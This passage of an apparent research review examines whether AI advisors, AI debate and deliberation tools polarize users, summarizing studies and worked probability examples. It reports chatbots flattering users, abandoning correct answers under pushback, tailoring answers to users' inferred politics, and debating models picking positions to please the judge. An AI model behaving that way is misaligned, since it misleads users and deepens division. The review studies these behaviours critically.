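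In the experiments that made people's beliefs less extreme, the researchers chose which side the chatbot would argue for. Costello and colleagues' chatbot always gave believers evidence against their conspiracy theory, and Hruschka and Appel's always opposed the user's position. An everyday advisor may have a similar effect when the question has a well-supported answer and one camp has it wrong. People who ask whether a video shows what others claim will probably all get the same answer, whichever one they hoped for. There is less reason to expect such agreement when people ask for help thinking about tax reform, because an honest advisor can offer good arguments for several positions and users decide which ones to pursue.

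Matthews notes that, according to OpenAI's research, about half of ChatGPT use is asking for information or advice, rather than having it write something or carry out a task. That figure doesn't separate questions about disputed facts from questions more like Rosa's and Sam's. Matthews is also unsure how often long conversations lead a chatbot to adopt the user's view of reality.

The effect on society also depends on what people would be doing if they weren't talking to a chatbot. Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, considers this comparison essential to any judgment about chatbots. Hewitt and colleagues' control group talked about travel, and Hruschka and Appel's talked about firefighters, so neither experiment compares chatbots with social media. Chatbots could reduce division if they mostly replace partisan feeds, even if open conversations with them leave users slightly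 further apart. But if they replace conversations with neighbors who disagree, users would also lose any moderating effect those neighbors had.

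## The case that AI advisors will drive users apart

An AI advisor could drive its users apart by giving them different evidence, for example by telling each of them what they want to hear. It could also do so while giving everyone the same answer, if some users trust it and others don't.

### Ten arguments, five on each side

Suppose there are ten independent arguments about the claim that rent control reduces the supply of housing. Five support the claim, each doubling its odds, and five oppose it, each halving them. Nina starts out 60% confident in the claim and Omar 40%. If both read all ten arguments, the effects cancel out and neither changes their confidence.

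Now suppose each asks an advisor that shows them only five of the ten, four that support their view and one that opposes it. Nina's odds double four times and halve once, so they rise from 1.5 to 12, a probability of 0.92. Omar's fall from 2/3 to 1/12, a probability of 0.08.

| What each user reads | Nina | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| All ten arguments | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Three that suit the user, two that don't | 0.75 | 0.25 |
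| Four that suit the user, one that doesn't | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Four for the claim and one against, for both users | 0.92 | 0.84 |

Nina and Omar weigh each argument correctly, but they treat the five as if nobody had selected them. If Nina knew that the advisor would find her four favorable arguments whether or not the claim was true, she would learn nothing from seeing them and would stay at 0.60. Following Bayes' rule perfectly doesn't protect someone who misunderstands how the advisor chose its arguments. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a model in which even an ideal Bayesian can spiral into a false belief. The user proposes a hunch, the chatbot affirms it, and the user comes back with a bolder version, which the chatbot affirms too.

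The last row of the table shows an advisor that is just as one-sided but treats everyone alike. It misleads both users but moves them in the same direction, narrowing the gap between them from 0.20 to 0.08. An advisor that tailors its evidence to each user therefore threatens agreement more than one with a fixed slant.

### Chatbots that agree with their users

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 3,285 people, on how agreeable chatbots affect political opinions. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the designs. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group's chatbot had instructions to affirm their views on gun control, another's to question them, and a third's had no special instructions.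 A control group talked about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal health care.

*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that an agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme by 2.68 percentage points and more certain by 4.04 points, while one that questioned people made their attitudes less extreme by 2.28 points. These changes are small, but they followed a single brief conversation, and the experiments don't show whether they would add up over months of use.

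The third experiment separated the effect of flattery from the effect of facts. Some of the agreeable and disagreeable chatbots gave people facts about the topic, while others only agreed or disagreed. When the chatbots gave facts, people ended up with more extreme attitudes after talking to the agreeable one than after talking to the disagreeable one. When they gave none, there was no difference. Agreement mostly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. So one-sided evidence moved people's attitudes, as it did with Nina and Omar.

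People also seem unlikely to correct for the selection. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, participants thought the agreeable chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased, and they preferred the agreeable ones when they had a choice. This is a problem for the optimists, whose best results come from chatbots that argue with their users.

The same thing may happen in private quarrels. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that AI models endorse the actions of people seeking personal advice 49% more often than human respondents do. After discussing a real conflict with a sycophantic model, people were surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. If both parties to a quarrel consulted such a model, each could become more convinced that the other was to blame.

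The usual reply is that developers can train chatbots to be less sycophantic. Rathje's first experiment offers some support for this, since GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase the extremity of participants' views. The partisan gap also stayed about the same after Hewitt and colleagues' open conversations.

But a chatbot that starts out balanced may give way when a user pushes back. Iyer describes a test of three companies' models on questions about mathematics and medicine. Objections that cited sources were the most likely to make a model switch from a correct answer to a wrong one. A user who cites a list of partisan articles might have a similar effect on a political answer.

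Developers also have a commercial reason to keep chatbots agreeable. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 would replace GPT-4o, and many users complained that the new model was cold. Futurism's *Calling a Spade a Shovel* reports that OpenAI promised to bring GPT-4o back within 24 hours and also made GPT-5 more sycophantic. Newer models have since replaced both, so these findings are better evidence of what users reward than of how current chatbots behave.

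### Answers that depend on the user's politics

An advisor can tailor its answers only if it has some idea of what the user believes. Users often reveal this, and a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations has more information about their beliefs.

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026), in *AI Pandering*, tested whether ChatGPT-4o and Grok give different answers to people with different politics. They had another AI model play five characters, ranging from a right-wing populist to an anti-establishment progressive. The characters argued with the chatbots about immigration, elections and vaccines, but never stated their ideology. At the end of each session, the researchers asked the chatbot factual questions.

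The answers varied most on whether many illegal immigrants voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT gave a clear "no" in over 85% of its answers to the centrist and liberal characters, but in only about 60% to 70% of its answers to the right-wing populist. Grok did so in about 75% of its answers to liberals and 65% of its answers to the populist. The other answers typically acknowledged "concerns" or "allegations" before reporting that investigations had found no evidence.

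On other questions there was little tailoring. ChatGPT rejected the claim that vaccines do more harm than good in almost every answer, whoever was asking, and Grok nearly always did too. Both overwhelmingly attributed global warming to human activity. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that chatbots adapt when they can hedge, and that a strong scientific consensus makes hedging harder. If so, tailoring should do the least harm where the evidence is clearest, although the election question shows that tailoring can occur even when one answer is well supported.

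A hedged "no" is weaker evidence against the claim than a flat "no". If a conservative gets the hedged answer and a liberal gets the flat one, and the conservative was already more inclined to believe the claim, the gap between their beliefs can grow, even in log-odds.

Tailoring may also affect what people read afterward. Both chatbots recommended more conservative news outlets to conservative characters and more liberal ones to liberal characters. Grok recommended conservative outlets, Fox News in particular, to a wider range of characters than ChatGPT did.

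*AI Pandering* also reports that the chatbots moved toward the user's original view in 60% to 90% of conversations. That figure probably overstates how often this happens in ordinary use, because the characters had instructions to win the chatbot over, and in one of the measures they judged their own success. No real people took part, so the study did not measure any change in human beliefs.

To see whether anything similar happens outside the laboratory, Bisbee and colleagues examined 7,674 political conversations between people and ChatGPT. They scored each side's vocabulary from −1 to +1, counting terms such as "undocumented worker" as liberal and "illegal immigrant" as conservative. They left out conversations in which the user had asked for a particular political perspective. When users' language was one point more conservative, ChatGPT's was about a third of a point more conservative.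 This shows that ChatGPT picks up its users' terms, not that it agrees with them. Picking up the terms may still matter, because they imply a view of the issue.

The effect of memory is harder to judge. In the conversations with the simulated characters, the chatbots' wording became more similar to the characters' as the exchange went on, and was more similar on topics that came later in the session. So what someone says about immigration may influence how a chatbot talks to them about elections. Both effects were small, and most of the adaptation happened early.

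One remedy is to personalize political answers less. An MIT study of 16 million chatbot responses about elections found that users can steer the answers (reported in Fortune, 2025). Cen, one of the researchers, suggests that chatbots start with a fairly generic answer and let the conversation develop from there. Everyone would then have the same starting point, but people would still ask different follow-up questions, as Rosa and Sam did about the monthly payments.

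### Chatbots with a political slant

Users could also get different evidence by choosing chatbots with different politics. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues tested how much a slanted chatbot affects people who don't share its politics. They recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats and randomly gave each person a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, without telling them it might be biased.

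In one task, people asked the chatbot about obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. In another, they acted as a city's mayor and divided money among four services, then discussed their budget with the chatbot and revised it. The table shows how the budgets changed when the chatbot's politics were the opposite of the user's.

| Average change in share of the budget, in percentage points | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
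|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

Every average moved toward the chatbot's side, but only half of the changes differed significantly from those among people who used the neutral version. The three versions used much the same persuasive techniques but emphasized different topics, such as safety and veterans' sacrifices in the conservative version and a more equal society in the liberal one.

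About 54% of the people who had a slanted chatbot recognized the slant, and the researchers found no sign that this protected them. (They couldn't randomly assign who noticed, and the groups were small, so a modest benefit could have escaped them.)

These results support the optimists as much as the pessimists, because people moved even toward a chatbot that opposed their politics. Slanted chatbots would widen the partisan gap mainly if people chose ones that shared their politics. People with a like-minded chatbot also shifted their budgets in its direction.

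So far, there is little sign that Americans are choosing chatbots along party lines. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults conducted in February, found that 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats use chatbots. In a survey by the market research firm EMI Research Solutions, 56% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats had recently used ChatGPT, and chatbots ranked in the same order of popularity across political groups. Only 8% of adults use Grok, the chatbot with the clearest link to a political figure, compared with 44% for ChatGPT (Pew Research Center, *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups*, 2026).

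Switching between the leading chatbots might not change much, since six companies' models had similar effects on opinion in DeliberationBench. But people can get a different slant by asking a chatbot to adopt one. Free Systems' *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* describes a trial web app that answers a political question neutrally, then offers a menu of ideological versions. Users could learn something from the other side's version, but they could also choose their own side's every time.

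### The same answer, with unequal trust

An advisor can divide people even if it gives them all the same answer. Suppose Kate, Luis and Mei all give a claim a probability of 0.5. The advisor tells each of them that the claim is true, but they disagree about how reliable the advisor is.

| | How often they think it says "true" of true claims | How often they think it says "true" of false claims | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterward |
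|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kate | 80% | 20% | 4 | 0.80 |
| Mei | 50% | 50% | 1 | 0.50 |
| Luis | 40% | 60% | 0.67 | 0.40 |

Mei thinks the answer is noise, so she doesn't change her belief. She and Kate agreed before the answer, but they are now 0.30 apart. Luis moves in the opposite direction from Kate because he thinks the advisor is worse than a coin toss. Ordinary doubt, however strong, can't produce that result. Luis has to believe that the advisor is more likely to call a claim true when it is false than when it is true.

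Thinking that an advisor has a political slant isn't enough either. Suppose Luis thinks the advisor favors Democrats, and that when claims help Democrats, it says "true" for 95% of the true ones and 70% of the false ones. If it tells him that such a claim is true, his probability that the claim is true should still rise slightly, from 0.50 to 0.58. If it says the claim is false, his probability should fall to 0.14, because the advisor rarely says that about claims that help Democrats. Similarly, conservatives who think Grok favors their side had extra reason to believe it when it contradicted them about the shooting in Minneapolis.

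Trust can also depend on agreement, as it did among O'Connor and Weatherall's simulated scientists. A user who trusts an advisor less each time it contradicts them could eventually stop learning from it, while someone who began closer to its view would keep listening.

### Which party trusts AI more

Partisan differences in trust have grown quickly in the United States. Gottfried and colleagues found that 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Two years earlier, the parties did not differ meaningfully. Over the same period, lack of confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose 20 points to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. The presidency changed parties between the two surveys, so some of this change probably reflects who was in office more than what people had learned about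 AI.

Company reputations have also become more partisan. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's score in the Axios Harris poll was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. Anthropic, which had refused to let the Trump administration use its technology for mass domestic surveillance, had a gap of only 1 point.

In a February poll, YouGov (2026) likewise found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust AI, but 58% of Americans didn't trust it much or at all. When YouGov asked around the start of April, most Americans also had low trust in AI to make unbiased decisions. Only 8% trusted it a great deal to do so, and 24% a fair amount.

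When people judge political answers, however, the suspicion seems to be reversed. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had more than 10,000 Americans judge the slant of 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. For 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all of the models' answers as left-leaning, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Democrats and Republicans agreed on the slant's general direction. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that people rated Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted.

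So Republicans have warmed to the company whose answers people saw as leaning furthest left. Trust in a company evidently differs from trust in what its chatbot says about politics, and only trust in the answers determines how far a political answer should move someone. It is therefore hard to predict from the surveys which party would discount an advisor's answers more.

Developers may be able to reduce the perceived slant. In Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study, instructing the models to be neutral made people see less left-leaning bias, and the change was especially clear among Republicans. That could make trust more equal, but political leaders also influence how people see chatbots, regardless of how the chatbots answer. President Trump has issued an executive order against "woke AI", and left-wing organizers have started a campaign called QuitGPT.

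### Accepting corrections from a suspect source

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested how such attacks affect a chatbot's influence. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that every job an immigrant takes is one less for a citizen. Each person discussed one of these beliefs for three rounds with ChatGPT, which was instructed to argue for the economists' view without making up evidence.

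Before the conversation, some people read that ChatGPT's training data favored the opposing party. Others also read facts suggesting that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had ties to that party. Republicans, for example, learned about Altman's donations to Democrats and saw a photograph of him with Nancy Pelosi, while Democrats saw one of him with Donald Trump. The table shows how much agreement with the mistaken belief fell, on a scale from 0 to 4.

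| Warning | Average fall in agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 1.20 |
| The training data favors the other party | 0.93 |
| The same, plus Altman's apparent ties to that party | 0.86 |

The stronger warning reduced the chatbot's influence by 28%, with a margin of error from 16% to 40%. The share of people who gave up the belief entirely fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. A general warning that AI systems can be biased had no detectable effect, so the reduction came from the suggestion that the chatbot was on the other side. The stronger warning had a similar effect on Democrats and Republicans.

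The warned groups still moved well toward the economists' view. Their average response fell between Kate's and Mei's, closer to Kate's. This fits Fisher's finding that people who noticed a chatbot's slant followed it anyway, and Guess and Coppock's finding that people can update on evidence they rate poorly. These results suggest that unequal trust will usually make people move by different amounts, not in opposite directions.

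Conversations can still divide people by changing their beliefs by different amounts. If two people held the same mistaken belief equally strongly and only one had read the stronger warning, they would end up about a third of a point apart on average after identical conversations. If politicians in only one party attacked an advisor, a partisan gap could open in this way on questions where the parties had agreed.

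People kept engaging with the chatbot despite the warnings, and those who read the stronger one wrote more and argued more, much as Edwards and Smith's students spent longer on arguments they disliked. But the experiment required everyone to talk to the chatbot, while people outside it can avoid an advisor they distrust. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (Caucus AI, 2026) describes a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered voters in which only 15% said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. The share who said they were very unlikely to was 58% overall, 60% among Democrats, 54% among Republicans and 68% among independents. Because refusal is this common in every group, chatbots may separate people who use them for politics from those who don't more than they separate the two parties.

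## AI debate before judges who already disagree

An AI advisor can divide its users by giving them different evidence. But in AI debate, two systems argue for opposite answers before a judge, and everyone who watches sees the same case for each side. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method as a way to train AI systems whose work people can't check unaided. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gives the example of a model that writes code for people who can't tell from reading it whether it will run. If those people can follow an argument about the code, their verdicts can still reward the more honest system.

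### How a debate works

Both debaters see the question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge then picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. Irving and his coauthors give the example of choosing where to go on vacation. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans toward it. The first debater points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind.

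AI debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." To refute a liar, an honest opponent needs to find only one flaw that the judge can recognize. If the claim is true, a debater who wants to win should tell the truth.

It also means the judge doesn't have to master the whole subject. Suppose a debater says there are 80,000 prime numbers below one million, when there are 78,498. No judge could count them all. But the debater must also say how many there are in each half of the range, and the two figures must add up to 80,000. At least one of them is false, and the opponent points to a false one. The debater then splits that half the same way. After about twenty rounds a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

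Irving and colleagues tested a simple form of debate with an image classifier as the judge. The debaters could see a whole handwritten digit, but the classifier received only six of its pixels. Given random pixels, it identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar each claimed a digit and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, it chose the honest debater's digit 88.9% of the time, although choosing between only two digits made its task easier. Unlike a person, the classifier had no opinion about the image beforehand.

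### Why a debate is also mixed evidence

A debate gives judges mixed evidence, like the two death penalty studies in the 1979 experiment. Whether the judges' views then converge depends on whether they agree about who won.

Suppose the debater with the right answer makes the stronger case 70% of the time. Tara starts out 80% confident in a claim and Yusuf 20% confident. If both think the debater defending the claim did better, the debate gives each of them a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.3 in favor of the claim. Tara's confidence rises to 90% and Yusuf's to 37%. If each thinks their own side did better, Tara's confidence still rises to 90%, but Yusuf's falls to 10%.

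Debate has one advantage over a pair of studies, because the opposing debater points out the flaws in the argument a judge likes. This may not be enough, since the students in the 1979 experiment also read criticisms of both studies.

Irving and his coauthors also worry that people might "believe whatever they want to hear". Because a debate follows a single line of argument, the honest debater's case may rest on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. For example, two debaters discussing a vaccine trial may never defend the honesty of the agency that ran it, and a judge who doubts the agency will then find the debate irrelevant. The remedies they suggest include taking a majority vote of several judges and identifying which questions people can't judge reliably. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argue that only experiments with people can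 settle such doubts.

### Judges with opposing views of COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, surveyed 650 Americans and selected 68 as judges for such an experiment, half with mainstream views of COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. The skeptics believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral aerosols than surgical masks.

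In each debate, one copy of GPT-4o argued for "true" and another for "false" over three rounds, and the judge could question both. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single copy argued for one answer, which was right in about half the sessions. The AI systems could cite both reliable and unreliable sources, which the judges never saw directly. Each condition had 448 sessions, and judges gave their answer before and after each one.

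| Share of correct answers | Mainstream judges | Skeptical judges |
|---|---|---|
| Before debate | 64.2% | 62.0% |
| After debate | 71.1% | 69.0% |
| Before consultancy | 63.4% | 59.3% |
| After consultancy | 56.0% | 64.3% |

Debate improved both groups by about seven points. Consultancy improved the skeptics by five points and made the mainstream judges worse by more than seven.

Most of the damage came from sessions in which a mainstream judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. Only 39.5% of those judges kept the right answer, compared with 60.9% of skeptics in the same position. When the consultant contradicted them, mainstream judges switched to the consultant's answer about two-thirds of the time, and skeptics about half the time. This seems at odds with Rahman and colleagues' claim that a consultant's disagreement "frequently triggers resistance".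 Judges moved toward the case they heard, as people usually do in persuasion experiments, and that case was often wrong.

Debate also made the judges' confidence more realistic. One measure of this is the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence and the result (1 if they were right and 0 if wrong). Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Debate improved the judges' score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335.

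The comparison between debate and consultancy is weaker than it looks because the researchers didn't randomly assign judges to the two conditions. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favoring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Those judges knew little more about the claims at the outset, but they may have been better at weighing arguments, and they had already practiced. It is also unclear whether debate helps mainstream judges more than skeptics. Its advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for skeptics, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

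### Accuracy is not agreement

Both groups became more accurate after debate, but they didn't necessarily agree more. Suppose two people judge ten claims true or false, and each gets seven right. They agree on all ten if they miss the same three, but on only four if they miss different ones. Their agreement can even fall as their accuracy rises, for example if they start with the same four mistakes and end with three different ones each.

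For a true-or-false claim, two people agree when both are right or both are wrong. If one is right with probability *p*, the other with probability *q*, and their errors are independent, then

$$P(\text{agree}) = pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

By this estimate, a mainstream judge and a skeptic who assess the same claim would agree 53% of the time before debate and 58% after it. With consultancy, they would agree 52% of the time both before and after. Debate would therefore turn about one disagreement in ten into an agreement.

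The errors probably aren't independent, however. If each group's mistakes came from its views of the pandemic, the two groups would tend to miss different claims and agree less often than these figures suggest. If the mistakes came from not knowing the same obscure facts, the groups would tend to miss the same claims and agree more often. The accuracy figures after debate are compatible with any rate of agreement from 40% to 98%. Rahman and his coauthors report how often people agreed with AI judges that assessed the same claims, but not how often mainstream and skeptical judges agreed with each other.

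It is also unclear how much the skeptics and mainstream judges initially disagreed. They began with nearly the same accuracy, and some of the claims have little to do with the political dispute. One such claim is that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure to the virus. Both groups may have been guessing.

### Debates about unfamiliar science

Disagreement is easier to see clearly in an experiment where the true answer always favors the same camp. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes such an experiment, using ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. Participants first answered a question about a general belief, such as whether anyone has built aircraft that fly reliably at supersonic speed. They then chose between two specific statements that fit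 the opposing beliefs. In the supersonic example, the statements were that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and that it funded research into them and concluded that they weren't viable.

The five experiments had 507 participants, and each person saw only one debate or consultancy session. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated over three rounds. Among the 92 people in the main debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), with 19 people switching to the right answer and 4 switching away from it. Among the 80 people in the consultancy experiment, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, with 16 switching to the right answer and 18 switching away from it. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, a larger increase than after debate.

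The debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve. Its final accuracy was only nine points higher than the consultancy group's, and with samples this small, that difference could easily be due to chance.

Consultancy also had little chance of raising accuracy in either study, because the consultant was told to defend a wrong answer about half the time. A judge who always adopted its answer would be right only about half the time. Ordinary chatbots aren't given that instruction. These experiments suggest that hearing both sides is better than relying on an advisor that may well be wrong, but they don't compare debate with a generally reliable advisor.

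The results for the two camps are more relevant to disagreement. The true statement always fitted one camp's general belief, so the difference in accuracy between the camps is also the difference between their answers. The table shows this difference for people and for three AI models that judged debates on the same topics. The researchers told the models which general belief to hold.

| Share choosing the true statement, before and after debate | Judges with the true general belief | Judges with the false general belief | Difference between them, in points |
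|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61.7% → 70.2% | 20.0% → 44.4% | 42 → 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% | 93 → 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% | 78 → 85 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% | 70 → 94 |

Both groups moved toward the true statement, and the gap between them shrank by more than a third. This is the best direct evidence that AI debate can bring people with opposing beliefs closer together, but it is weak because each group had fewer than fifty people and neither group's improvement was statistically significant on its own.

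Copies of GPT-5.2 assigned opposing beliefs did the opposite, moving further apart after reading the same debates. This may be weak evidence about how the models reason. Their instructions told them to answer from their assigned perspective but also to revise it if the debate gave them good enough reasons, and a model could resolve that conflict by staying in character. The result still matters for proposals to replace human judges with AI. Rahman and his coauthors suggest that AI judges with human personas could help supervise other systems, because theirs were right after 78.5% of debates, compared with 70.1% for people. But a model imitating skeptics may respond to a debate quite differently from real skeptics.

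If a debate corrects someone's answer to one question but leaves the general belief behind it intact, they may go wrong again on the next question. Carro and colleagues tested this by showing another 89 people a debate and then asking them a different question on the same topic. Accuracy was 50.6% on the question asked before the debate and 58.4% on the one asked after it. They take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions, mainly because the final figure is close to the 57.6% in the main experiment. But 58.4% was not significantly better than guessing (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests), and the true difference between the two experiments could be as large as 13 or 15 points in either direction, so it is still unclear whether the benefit carries over.

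### Panels of judges

Irving and his coauthors' suggestion of a majority vote has a simple mathematical basis. If three judges are each right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p).$$

Majority voting amplifies whatever tendency the judges already have. Suppose three judges vote independently and each is right with probability *p*. If *p* is 0.6, the majority is right with probability 0.65, so voting helps a little, but if *p* is 0.4, that probability falls to 0.35 and voting makes things worse.

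Carro and her coauthors tested voting with data they already had, by sorting people who had seen the same debate into 72 groups of three afterward. The majority's answer was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident judges, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Both gains were statistically significant, and the weighted vote was the most accurate method they tried with people.

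The panel's makeup still mattered a great deal. After the debate, the simple majority vote was right in 83.3% of groups where most members had begun with the true general belief, but in only 41.7% of groups where most had begun with the false one. Two panels drawn from different communities could therefore often reach opposite verdicts after watching the same debate. A vote also decides the panel's verdict without necessarily changing the minds of the members it overrules.

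Discussing the debate did not measurably improve accuracy in two experiments. In one, 127 people saw a debate and then discussed it in small online groups for three to ten minutes. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In the other, each person discussed the debate with two AI models that argued for opposite answers, and accuracy improved by about three points, too little to distinguish from chance.

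### Questions without a checkable answer

Both studies with human judges used factual claims that the researchers could mark right or wrong, but many lasting disagreements are about what a government should do or what is morally right. A debater in such a dispute can still misstate a fact, and an opponent can still expose the error. But when the facts aren't in doubt and two people weigh liberty and safety differently, neither debater has to lie, so the main reason for expecting the better answer to win no longer applies. Irving and his coauthors wondered whether a debate could talk people out of mistaken moral sentiments.

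*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) studied debates on moral dilemmas and other contested questions, but with an AI model as the judge. The researchers first recorded which side each debating model favored, then described a judge likely to favor the other side and let the model choose which position to defend. The models tended to choose the position that suited the judge. If both debaters did this in a real debate, the audience would not hear two sides, and audiences with different politics might hear different cases. Assigning positions to the debaters, as the studies with human judges did, prevents this.

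The models also won more often when they defended the side they already favored, even though another AI model rated their arguments for the opposite side as better written. This second result is harder to design around. A debate between two copies of one model could favor that model's opinion. If people responded as the AI judge did, the debate might bring them closer together by moving them all toward the model's view, on questions where nobody can check whether it is right.

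There is also a gap in the evidence on strong partisans. Carro and her coauthors deliberately chose topics on which people had weak opinions, such as supersonic aircraft, where few people would lose their friends' respect by changing their minds. Rahman's skeptics had firmer views, but they were paid participants who gave their verdicts privately. Neither study followed its judges up later, so nobody knows whether the corrections fade once people return to their usual sources or last for months, as some corrections from conversations with a single chatbot did. Both studies also required people to sit through the case against their own answer, whereas people choosing a chatbot tend to prefer one that agrees with them.

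## AI tools for group deliberation

The researchers arranged for the judges in the debate experiments to hear both sides, but people in an ordinary discussion hear whatever the other members happen to bring up. Sunstein (1999), in *The Law of Group Polarization*, reviews evidence that like-minded people usually grow more extreme by talking to one another. A group that leans toward gun control, for example, tends to favor it more strongly after discussing it. This effect, group polarization, differs from belief polarization because the members all move the same way. But it can still divide a society if supporters and opponents each talk only among themselves.

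Sunstein gives two main causes, one of which is social pressure. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, people had to say which of three lines matched a fourth. They normally got this wrong less than 1% of the time, but they got it wrong 36.8% of the time when the rest of the group, who were secretly working with Asch, gave a wrong answer.

The other cause is a one-sided supply of arguments. Suppose four people each know two arguments for raising the minimum wage that the other three haven't heard, and all four know the same argument against it. If each argument doubles or halves the odds that a raise would do good, and they began at even odds, each is 67% confident before they meet. After they share their arguments, they all know eight for a raise and one against, and each is 99% confident. Like Nina and Omar, they have overlooked how one-sided their supply was, since a room full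 of opponents could have produced eight arguments against a raise.

### How a deliberative poll changes the discussion

A deliberative poll brings together people with different views and gives them arguments they might not raise themselves. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on America in One Room, which brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. The voters discussed 47 policy proposals in groups of about 13 and, between discussions, questioned panels of experts who disagreed with one another. A control group of 844 people answered the same surveys but stayed at home.

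Democrats and Republicans were sharply divided over 26 of the proposals. After the weekend they were closer together on 22 of these, and the movement was statistically significant on 19, according to Stanford News (2021). The table shows average support for three immigration proposals on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.1 → 4.7 | 3.8 → 2.3 |
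| Issue more visas for low-skilled workers | 7.3 → 8.2 | 4.5 → 6.4 | 2.8 → 1.8 |
| Give aid to Central America | 7.5 → 7.2 | 3.8 → 4.7 | 3.7 → 2.5 |

On the first two proposals, both parties moved in the liberal direction, and the gap shrank because Republicans moved further. The same was true of four of the five divisive immigration proposals. This is parallel updating, as in Coppock's experiments. But the Dallas gap over the Green New Deal grew from 4.6 to 5.0, although that change was too small to distinguish from chance. The narrowing on immigration was also unusually large compared with the average across the four polls in DeliberationBench.

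Fishkin and colleagues think partisans had mostly formed their views from one side's arguments, so a fair hearing of the other side gave them more reason to move toward it than away. They credit several features of the event. Experts with opposing views checked the briefing materials for balance. Moderators brought up arguments that nobody in the group had mentioned and kept their own opinions to themselves. The groups didn't vote or try to agree, and people gave their final answers in confidential questionnaires, so they had little reason to go along with the group. Sunstein also noticed that groups in deliberative polls don't systematically become more extreme, and attributed this to the briefing materials.

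The weekend combined all of these features, so it can't show which ones mattered. Fishkin and colleagues say that in earlier polls, people who received only the information barely changed their opinions. The arguments in a balanced briefing may cancel out where those in a one-sided article wouldn't, which could explain why a single article or video was enough to change opinions in the experiments. The changes after the weekend may not last. A PolicyEd summary (2022) says participants became more moderate in the short run but ultimately went back to their old views.

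### How the Habermas Machine works

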